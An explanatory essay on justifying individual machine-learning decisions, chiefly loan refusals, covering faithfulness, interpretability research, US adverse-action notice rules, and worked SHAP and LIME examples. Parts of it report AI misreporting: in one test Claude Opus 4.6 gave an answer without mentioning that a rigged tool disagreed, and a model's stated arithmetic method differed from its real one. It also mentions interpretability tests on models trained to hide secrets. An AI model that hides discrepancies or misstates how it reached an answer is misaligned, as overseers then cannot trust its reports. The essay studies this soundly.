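# Justifying Individual Machine Learning Decisions in Ordinary Language

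## What it means to justify one output of a learned system

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place or a benefit. A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The person the decision is about (the decision-subject) may ask why it was made. Most decision-subjects have no technical training, so the answer has to be in ordinary language, and it has to explain that one decision, not the system in general. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on what a good answer would be, and some of their disagreements arise because they mean different things by "explanation" or "justification".

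### From features to a decision

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with records of past loans. Each record contains the borrower's features, such as income or the number of missed payments, and what happened to the loan. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure compares the formula's predictions with what the borrowers did, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. After training, the numbers stay fixed. The lender then uses the formula to calculate a score from a new applicant's features and compares that score with a threshold to decide yes or no.

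People choose the records, the features, the outcome to predict and the threshold, but nobody specifies how much a missed payment should count against an applicant. Training determines that, and in a large neural network (a model built from layers of simple arithmetical units) the effect of a missed payment may be spread across millions of numbers. An engineer with access to the model can print all of them and still not have a rule to read out to the applicant.

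In an invented example, a lender's model scores applications using two features, and the lender approves any application that scores 55 points or more.

| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 70 | Approve |
| Low | No | 60 | Approve |
| High | Yes | 50 | Refuse |
| Low | Yes | 30 | Refuse |

The applicant has a low income and missed payments, scores 30, and is refused. Even this model is hard to put into words. Low income alone takes 10 points off the best score, and missed payments alone take off 20, but together they take off 40, 10 more than the sum. So "missed payments lower the score by 20 points" is true for someone with a high income, but this applicant's missed payments lower the score by 30 points, from 60 to 30.

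### Explaining an output and justifying it

An explanation of an output describes what made the system produce it. A justification gives reasons why that particular decision is right, or at least defensible. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology, where a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how the decision-maker reached it. Legal writers sometimes define the terms differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation, meaning the main factors behind a decision, as one part of a justification, which must also show that the decision is right and just. That definition suits judges, because the law expects them to decide on the grounds stated in their judgments. The factors behind a learned model's score may not be good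 grounds for the decision, so it is safer to keep the two terms distinct.

Philosophers draw a similar, older distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adopts from T. M. Scanlon. A motivating reason is the one for which somebody acts. In the encyclopedia's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would benefit children just as much, but her motivating reason would not count in favour of it.

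In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor and he knows that donating puts other people at risk.

A model has no motives, so talk of its reasons needs some care. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether accounts of AI should be modelled on motivating reasons or on explanatory reasons, a third kind that many philosophers recognise. If Peter has betrayed John and John punches him, the betrayal is John's motivating reason, while John's knowledge of it explains the punch. Strictly speaking, then, the features of an application can only explain a score. Calling one of them the motivating reason for a refusal does little harm if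 the term means the consideration that actually affected the result and does not imply that the software weighed it.

Suppose that the lender's model also uses the applicant's postcode, and that the postcode lowered the score enough to change the decision. "Your postcode lowered the score" is a true explanation, but it does not justify the decision, because where somebody lives is not in itself a reason to think they will not repay. The postcode may stand in for something that is such a reason, or for something the law forbids a lender to use, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a starker case, in which a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs weighs all the proper medical factors and then lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule, and understanding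 it makes people stop trusting it.

The reverse failure is harder to notice. Suppose a loan officer reviews the refused application and finds that rent and existing debts use up the applicant's whole income, leaving nothing for the instalments. That is a good reason to refuse the loan, but it does not explain the model's score of 30 if the model never received rent or debts as features. This after-the-fact justification may well be enough for an applicant who asks, "Should I have got this loan?" It would not show that the refusal was not based on the postcode.

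Babic and colleagues argue that current methods for explaining complex models are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot. People can supply normative reasons through ordinary moral argument, and on their view these are the reasons decision-subjects have a right to. Their proposal is strongest where the result can be judged on its merits. It is weaker where the complaint is about how the decision was reached, as in discrimination, because a decision supported by good reasons may still have been made for a bad one.

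A system-level justification defends the use of a system as a whole, whatever the system produces in one case. A lender might show, for example, that applicants who score below 55 default far more often than the rest, and that the model makes fewer mistakes than the lender's loan officers did. A lottery is the clearest example. Babic and colleagues suggest that drawing lots for scarce vaccine could be justifiable in an emergency, though they think it would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs. A fair draw may be defensible even though nothing about the person who loses counts in favour of their losing. Unlike a lottery, a loan model is supposed to respond to facts about the applicant, and it can be as accurate as the lender claims and still wrongly reject someone who would have repaid.

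### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

If an explanation is an account of what produced the output, its faithfulness is how closely it matches what really drove that output. Its plausibility is how well it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge will act on it.

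Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the model relied on. Concern about unfaithful explanations has grown with language models, which write fluent prose about their own outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance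 on spurious correlations or on evidence that does not support its answer.

Testing an explanation's faithfulness means experimenting on the model. One test is whether the features named in the explanation are enough by themselves to produce the output. Another is whether the output goes away when those features are removed. For the loan, "missed payments" passes both tests because missed payments alone give a score of 50, which is a refusal, and without them the score rises to 60. "Low income" fails both. If an applicant has a bankruptcy and a recent default, either of which alone would have led to refusal, "You were bankrupt" passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the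 general definition leaves choices open, and that these must be settled partly by the setting, such as the purpose of the notice that a US lender must send after a refusal.

An explanation short enough to read probably can't be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation of a complex model is an approximation and so loses information, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, likewise require only that a practical explanation be at least approximately true. This seems right, provided the approximation doesn't mislead the person about what they care about. Telling an applicant that missed payments were the main problem leaves out the interaction with income but does no harm. If the same applicant were told that low income was the main problem,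 they would look for a better-paid job, and their next application would score 50.

### What people want reasons for

People mostly ask for explanations when something unexpected happens, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that a breach of ethical or social norms can also make an event stand out. An applicant who is refused a loan may simply want to understand what happened, and Miller reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that such understanding serves prediction and control. The applicant may suspect an error, such as an on-time payment that the lender recorded as missed. Applicants may also want reasons so that they can object to the refusal or, if they accept it, plan what to do next. Whether the lender morally owes them those reasons is a separate question.

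The last two purposes are called recourse and contestability. Recourse is information on what a person can change to get a different decision in future. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it revoked. The two can conflict, because advising someone on how to score better next time means treating the present decision as settled. An applicant who learns that a clean record would have brought the score to 60 knows what to work towards. But to overturn the refusal, the applicant needs to know which payments the lender counted, and perhaps why missed payments should weigh so much more for people with low incomes.

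### When a lay person can assess a reason

None of these purposes requires a complete account of the computation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that such an account would still be an explanation however complicated it became, and that complexity only makes it harder to understand. Besold and Uckelman instead require an explanation to be relevant to the question and to leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way. On either view, two kinds of research may succeed without giving the applicant anything to assess. They are mechanistic interpretability, which works out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour, and research on generalisation, which studies a model's success on cases outside its training data.

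A reason meant for a lay person to assess should use familiar concepts, such as "You missed two payments last year", rather than list the model's internal numbers. Miller treats explanation as a kind of conversation, in which speakers fit their words to what the listener already knows, and doubts that lay users can make sense of a raw chain of causes, however well a system displays it.

A reason should also cite few factors. Miller found that people rarely expect the whole cause of an event and pick out one or two causes from a great many. In an experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to three separate ones. Tania Lombrozo later found that people still leaned towards the simpler explanation, though less strongly, when given figures showing that the combination of separate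 causes was more likely. People also favour explanations that fit what they already believe. A false reason can therefore be attractive because it is simple and matches those beliefs. A short reason can also leave out information people need. In a study of song recommendations that Miller describes, accurate but incomplete explanations led to more requests for clarification.

Miller's central finding is that people mostly ask why something happened instead of something else, which the literature calls the foil. A refused applicant usually means "why did you refuse me when I hoped you would approve me?", and a good answer cites what separates the two outcomes. In the loan example, that is the missed payments, since without them the same low income would have scored 60. The foil is not always so obvious. "Why me and not my neighbour?" and "why this year and not last year?" may need quite different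 answers, and a lender that guesses the wrong foil can give a true but useless reply. Statistics about other people may not answer the question either. Miller imagines a student who asks why an exam earned only 50 per cent and is told that most students got about 50 per cent, when the student wants to know what was wrong with this paper.

Finally, the reason has to contain a claim that somebody can check. Besold and Uckelman compare "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" to telling a child "because I said so", since both appeal to authority and give no insight into how the answer came about. A lender's letter could instead say, "We refused your application because our records show two missed payments last year. With the same income and no missed payments you would have scored 60, and we approve at 55." The applicant can look up the payments in a bank statement and judge whether it is fair for a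 lender to count them. The applicant cannot check the figure of 60, because that requires running the model again without the missed payments, and the applicant does not have the model.

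## A sum done by a language model: its stated reason, its mechanism and why networks generalise

A sum shows clearly how an answer, the reason stated for it and the process behind it can differ, because a sum is easier to check than a decision about a loan. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) asked one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 36+59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got there, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model had used a different method.

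### How the model added 36 and 59

While a network processes a text, each of its units takes a numerical value, called an activation. A unit usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so its activation means little by itself. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million components, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. (They call these components "features", but they are not features in the sense of a loan applicant's income.) They then mapped which components strengthened which others as the model worked out its answer. To find out what the arithmetic components responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

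The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path roughly estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other included a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and this component promoted answers ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but schools do not teach the rest of its method.

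The map describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested such hypotheses by suppressing or swapping components in the original model and watching its output. The last-digit component also became active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers swapped in the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the component is labelled correctly. However, the method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

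Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's stated method differs from its real one because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through many small adjustments that made its predictions more accurate. Nothing required the explanation it learned to give to match the method it learned to use.

### Why the schoolbook method still justifies the answer

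The model's reply is an unfaithful explanation of its output but an excellent justification for it. Anyone who learned addition at school can follow the steps and see that the answer is 95, without trusting the model. The same steps would justify 95 if it had come from a pocket calculator or a lucky guess.

They would also justify it if it had come from a language model that adds differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its position on several circles, each for the remainder after division by a different number. To add 6 and 8, it separately computes the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and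 10. These are 0, 4 and 4, which fit 14. It uses the same mechanism to find the month six months after August, by converting August to 8, adding 6 and converting 14 back to February.

A justification can be this independent of the mechanism because whether a sum is correct does not depend on how anyone reached the answer. Lending has no standard as clear as that, and a sound reason for refusing a loan would not tell an applicant who suspects that their postcode affected the decision whether it did. The problem with the model's reply is that the words "I carried" describe what happened inside the model. The same steps written impersonally would justify 95 equally well without making that claim.

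### Why a trained network does well on cases it never saw

Neither the schoolbook method nor the two paths explains why training produced a network that can do sums it had never seen. The last-digit component is part of the explanation for sums, since it works for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. But a network with enough adjustable numbers could instead have memorised its examples and failed on everything else. Researchers who study generalisation try to explain why that usually doesn't happen.

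An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the question of why networks generalise pressing. The researchers trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones, so that a cat might be labelled a truck. One network, with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers, learned every training example in both cases. On new photographs it scored between 86 and 89 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give. On a larger collection, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a network still learned 95.20 per cent of them, even though the researchers had not adjusted the training settings.

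Networks' ability to learn random labels was a problem for the standard theory, which guarantees a small gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new cases, provided that the range of models the method could produce is limited enough. The range here is so wide that any guarantee covering all of it would have to allow for a gap of about 90 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Another theory relied on the stability of the training procedure, meaning how little the result changes when one example is replaced. That measure ignores the labels, so it cannot be used to distinguish the network that does well on new cases from the one trained on random labels.

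Some researchers had credited regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues switched off the techniques they tested on this network, and it still classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 89.05 per cent with them on. Regularisation helped, but it was not the main reason for the network's success.

The most popular answer since then is that training favours simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model with a mild preference for simplicity can be expected to generalise, that this is not unique to neural networks, and that long-standing mathematical frameworks already describe it rigorously. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) are less satisfied with appeals to simplicity in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.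 The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts call an individual model simple, and they know of no theorem that connects this second kind of simplicity to success on new cases. They add that how simple a model looks depends on the language used to describe it.

A theorem from October 2026 approaches the problem from another side. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network whose settings someone picks at random from all those that fit the training data. They prove that the network will probably do well on new cases if a much smaller network could also have produced the correct outputs. The small network can be built into the large one in so many ways that good settings vastly outnumber bad ones. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound on the error is

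w × d × W × D / n

where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its adjustable numbers but only doubles the bound. Nobody could carry out such a random draw in practice, so the theorem does not describe real training. It does suggest that the training procedure need not be especially clever. It also moves the simplicity into the world: for a loan model, one would have to assume that a small network could capture how borrowers behave.

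In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and twelve other theorists concede that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they see a theory emerging that mostly predicts aggregate statistics of training. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

### What a refused applicant could do with each answer

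The three kinds of answer differ in ways that matter to someone who has been refused a loan.

| | Justification of one output | Mechanistic account | Theory of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is about | One answer, such as 95 or a refusal | The computation inside a trained network | The training process and its results across many cases |
| Evidence for it | Facts and rules, such as bank records and arithmetic | Tracing and altering internal components | Theorems, and experiments on many networks |
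| Who can assess it | Anyone who can look up the facts and follow the rule | Specialists with access to the model | Researchers in the field |
| What it lets the applicant do | Correct a fact or dispute a rule | Little alone, though an expert might find a hidden factor | Nothing about their own case |

Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does. An engineer, a regulator and a loan applicant need different knowledge, so no single answer will do for all of them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in this field generally means understanding how a model works, not how the world works. Much of what the applicant wants to know is about the world, such as whether they missed those payments and whether people who miss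 payments fail to repay.

A lender can defend its model without any theory of generalisation by testing it on past loans kept out of the training data. A good result supports a system-level justification. The theory might explain why the result was good, but neither the test nor the theory shows whether a particular decision was justified.

### Putting activations into words

The division between mechanisms for specialists and reasons for everyone would weaken if software could translate activations into plain language. Several groups have trained language models to do this. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the oracle, to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. They tested it on models trained to keep secrets. The oracle identified a hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best earlier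 interpretability method, and a secret word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent. When the secrets were facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, its accuracy was about 14 per cent for models with public weights and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These tests are hard because the answer never appears in the text the examined model reads. But the scores are far too low to rely on the oracle's answers in a letter to an applicant, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a trial on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check.

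In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a pair of models. The first describes a language model's activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, and the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. On a classification test, training raised accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent. The descriptions also have some causal connection to the language model's behaviour. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written rhyme and fed the difference back into the language model, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

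However, the descriptions often contained false claims. They were more accurate about themes than about details. For example, a text about Korean historical records might produce a description that named a chronicle the text never mentioned. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports earlier findings that existing tests of such tools can be passed using only the conversation transcript, and that the tools' output often reflects their own knowledge rather than the examined model's.

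If a lender's language model refused an application, a tool that describes activations in words might produce "applicant from a poor district, unlikely to repay". The applicant could read this but could not tell whether it was a finding or the tool's own guess. Even an accurate description would only show that the model represented the district at some point, not that the district changed the decision. The details an applicant would want to check, such as which payment was late, are the ones these tools most often get wrong. For now, an investigator can use the description as a lead, but it would be a mistake to send it to the applicant as a reason.

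### Whether a mechanism can check a reason or replace it

Researchers have already used such leads to check a model's report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate trace of its internal components supported this. A user would have wrongly believed that the number came from the tool, and checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because 491 was correct.

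A regulator could examine a lender's stated reasons in the same way. If the letter cites missed payments, an investigator could suppress the components that respond to the applicant's district and see whether the model still refuses the loan. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with a medical question about a pregnant patient. The model proposed asking about visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the components for pre-eclampsia, it proposed asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. An investigator can often learn as much by changing the application and seeing whether the decision changes. Looking inside the model is most useful when it infers something, such as the applicant's gender, from details scattered through the file, because there is then no single entry to change. But the methods for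 looking inside give insight into only a minority of prompts, so finding no hidden factor is weak evidence that there is none.

Better tools would reduce that weakness, but even a complete mechanism would not justify a decision. If the last-digit component had promoted 4 instead of 5, the model might have answered 94. The researchers could have traced that answer just as fully, but they would have needed arithmetic to know it was wrong. The two-path method can be justified starting from its mechanism, but only because arithmetic determines the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the rough estimate is always less than five away from the true sum, the last digit settles the answer.

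The threshold and the table of four scores already give the complete mechanism of the lender's two-feature model. An applicant who has read the table knows that poorer people lose more points for missed payments. The table doesn't show whether they should, which depends on how people repay and what is fair to them.

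## A credit denial in the United States: turning a score into stated reasons

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the main reasons for that particular refusal. Sending its table of scores is not enough. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. It hoped that having to give reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate and would help applicants learn where they had fallen short.

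### What the notice has to contain

Regulation B, maintained by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers every way of assessing credit, from a loan officer's judgement to a scoring system, according to the official comments reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*. A lender has 30 days to notify the applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice must either give specific reasons or mention the right to request them. The regulation requires the principal reasons and rules out answers such as "you did not meet our internal standards" or "you did not reach the passing score". A letter telling the applicant only that they scored 30 and needed 55 would therefore break the rules.

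The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official guide to this part of the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must describe factors it actually considered or scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. If a scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car, "age of automobile" belongs in the notice even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

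The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, though a thin one, but not a justification. Because the comments tie the reasons to the stage the applicant failed, the notice could not cite a good reason that a loan officer found only after the model had rejected the application, such as rent and debts that use up the applicant's income. If the application had passed the model and the officer had then rejected it, the notice would have to cite what the officer reviewed.

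Many lenders also buy a general credit score from an outside company. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes them disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries). According to the CFPB's comments, disclosing these factors does not replace giving the reasons for the loan decision itself.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

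Lenders could meet these requirements fairly easily while they used scorecards. A scorecard is a table that gives points for each feature, and the applicant's score is the total. Here is an invented one for the two features in the loan example, with the same passing score of 55.

| Feature | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | High | 30 |
| Income | Low | 20 |
| Missed payments | No | 40 |
| Missed payments | Yes | 20 |

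An applicant with a low income and missed payments gets 20 points for each feature, 40 in total, and fails. The CFPB's comments describe two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed. On this card, those people have a low income and no missed payments, and score 60. The applicant has the same points for income but 20 fewer for missed payments, so the only reason is missed payments.

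The other way is to compare the applicant with the average of everybody who applied. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, that average is 25 points for income and 30 for missed payments. The applicant is 5 points short on income and 10 short on missed payments, so a lender might well list both as reasons. Even with the simplest kind of model, the reasons depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and the regulation allows either comparison.

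The learned model in the loan example gives this applicant 30 points, not 40. No scorecard of this kind can reproduce the model's scores, because on a scorecard a low income lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. The lender has no scorecard entry to look up for the extra 10 points that the model deducts when the two problems occur together.

With two features, the lender could add a line to the card that takes off 10 points when both problems occur together. The notice could then name the combination as a reason. But 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and a large network can also respond to combinations of three, four or more.

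### The case for using a model that people can read

One response is to avoid opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that when a decision matters, the model should be simple enough to follow. Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely accurate. If it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that matches the model for 90 per cent of applicants is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

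Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team entered a lending model that groups features into small scorecards and combines the results. It did about as well as the opaque models the team compared it with. Rudin suggests expecting such results when many different models fit the data almost equally well, because there is then a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

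The loan example shows how much a lender can gain from looking for a simpler model. The invented scorecard gets one of the four scores wrong but makes all four decisions correctly. An even simpler rule, which refuses anyone with missed payments and approves everyone else, also makes all four decisions correctly. A lender that only needs to say yes or no could adopt that rule without changing any outcome, and could give missed payments as the reason for every denial. The detailed scores would matter only if the lender also used them for something else, such as setting interest rates.

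The usual reply is that these results come from tables of features that already mean something, like income and missed payments. A photograph consists of millions of pixels and a bank statement may contain thousands of lines of text, and no single pixel or word is a sensible item on a scorecard. Large neural networks have been far more accurate than simple models on such material. Rudin accepts that readable models are harder to build for this kind of data, and that they can take more effort and expertise in general. But she points to image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks.

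For ordinary consumer loans, where most of the data is tabular, I think Rudin's argument for readable models is the better starting point, and a lender who prefers an opaque model should show what advantage it offers. Accuracy matters to applicants, since a less accurate model turns away more people who would have repaid. A readable model can also still rely on a bad reason, although the reason is easier to find.

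### Dividing the score with Shapley values

A lender that keeps its complex model needs a way to work out which features lowered the score. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to the score. The most widely used is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members when some of them work better together.

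Shapley's idea was to let the members join one at a time, record how much the total changes as each one joins, and average the results over every possible order. For a model, the features take the place of the members. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give the standard formula. With slightly simpler symbols, the share of feature i is

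φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The value v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known or take the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change when feature i joins the set. The first is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

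The loan calculation starts from the strongest applicant, who has a high income and no missed payments and scores 70. The two features can be ordered in two ways, each with a weight of one half.

| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 → 60, −10 | 60 → 30, −30 |
| Missed payments first | 50 → 30, −20 | 70 → 50, −20 |
| Average | −15 | −25 |

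The two shares add up to −40, the whole gap between 70 and 30. Shapley values always have this property and three others: features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature that never changes the value gets nothing, and if a score is the sum of two models' scores, the shares add up in the same way. No other way of dividing the total has all four properties. In the loan example, these conditions split the 10 points from the combination equally, 5 to each feature. That is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model makes it the true division.

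The figures also depend on the starting point. If the lender starts from someone who only just passed, with a low income and no missed payments, the score falls from 60 to 30. Both people have the same income, so income's share is 0 and missed payments account for all 30 points. The formula in Popoola and Sheppard's survey starts instead from the average score over all applicants. With four equally common kinds of applicant, that average is 52.5, and the shares are −8.75 for income and −13.75 for missed payments. All three calculations are correct answers to different questions, but the notice would leave out income if the lender started from the person who only just passed.

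Using averages can cause a further problem when features are correlated. Suppose the file also records the applicant's district, which the model ignores, and that everyone with a low income, and nobody else, lives in a poor district. Learning the district is then as informative as learning the income, so the survey's formula gives each a share of about −4.2, although the district has no effect on the score. A notice that cited the district would break the CFPB's requirement to cite only factors that the system scored. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by varying the features independently, but they then have to score applicants who could not exist, such as a person with a high income in a poor district.

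The exact formula also takes a lot of computation because it requires a value for every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Most versions of SHAP therefore estimate the shares from a sample, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

### Imitating the model near one applicant with LIME

LIME takes another approach. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). A complicated model may behave simply among applications that closely resemble the one in question, so LIME fits a simple model there and uses that as the explanation. It chooses the simple model g that minimises

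L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model and x is the applicant. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x. In practice it is the sum, over many test cases z, of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where the weight πₓ(z) is larger the more z resembles x. The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity, often by limiting the number of features that g may use.

A program would go through the following steps for the loan:

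1. Make altered copies of the application, changing the income, the missed payments or both.
2. Run the lender's model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how little it differs from the real application.
4. Fit a scorecard to the weighted results and report the points for each feature.

Suppose the real application has weight 1, each copy with one change has weight w, and the copy with both changes has weight w², where w is between 0 and 1. The best-fitting scorecard then subtracts (20 + 10w) / (1 + w) points for low income and (30 + 20w) / (1 + w) points for missed payments. Each deduction is a weighted average of the two effects that feature can have.

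| Weight w of a copy with one change | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases count equally) | −15.0 | −25.0 |
| 0.5 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| 0.1 | −19.1 | −29.1 |
| Close to 0 | almost −20 | almost −30 |

When every case counts equally, LIME gives the same figures as the Shapley calculation that started from the best-placed applicant. As the weight moves towards the real applicant, the figures approach −20 and −30, the points each problem takes off the score of someone who also has the other. Together they come to 50 points, 10 more than the actual gap, because the extra loss from having both problems is now counted twice, once for each problem. Neither set of figures is wrong, but the person who runs LIME has to choose how quickly the weights fall, and there is no standard for what counts as near. With many features, the program also picks its test cases at random, so two runs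 on the same application can give different results.

### The notices that result

Regulation B does not require the lender to include any of these figures, so much of the difference between the methods disappears when the lender writes to the applicant.

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, compared with people who just passed | 0 | −20 | "We refused your application because of your missed payments." |
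| Scorecard, compared with all applicants | −5 | −10 | "We refused your application because of your missed payments and your income." |
| Shapley values, starting from the best-placed applicant | −15 | −25 | The same two reasons |
| LIME, weighted closely around the applicant | almost −20 | almost −30 | The same two reasons |

The scorecard rows use the invented card because the learned model has no points to look up. The shorter notice is better for this applicant. The longer one also cites income, which made no difference to the decision, so it wrongly suggests that a better-paid job would help.

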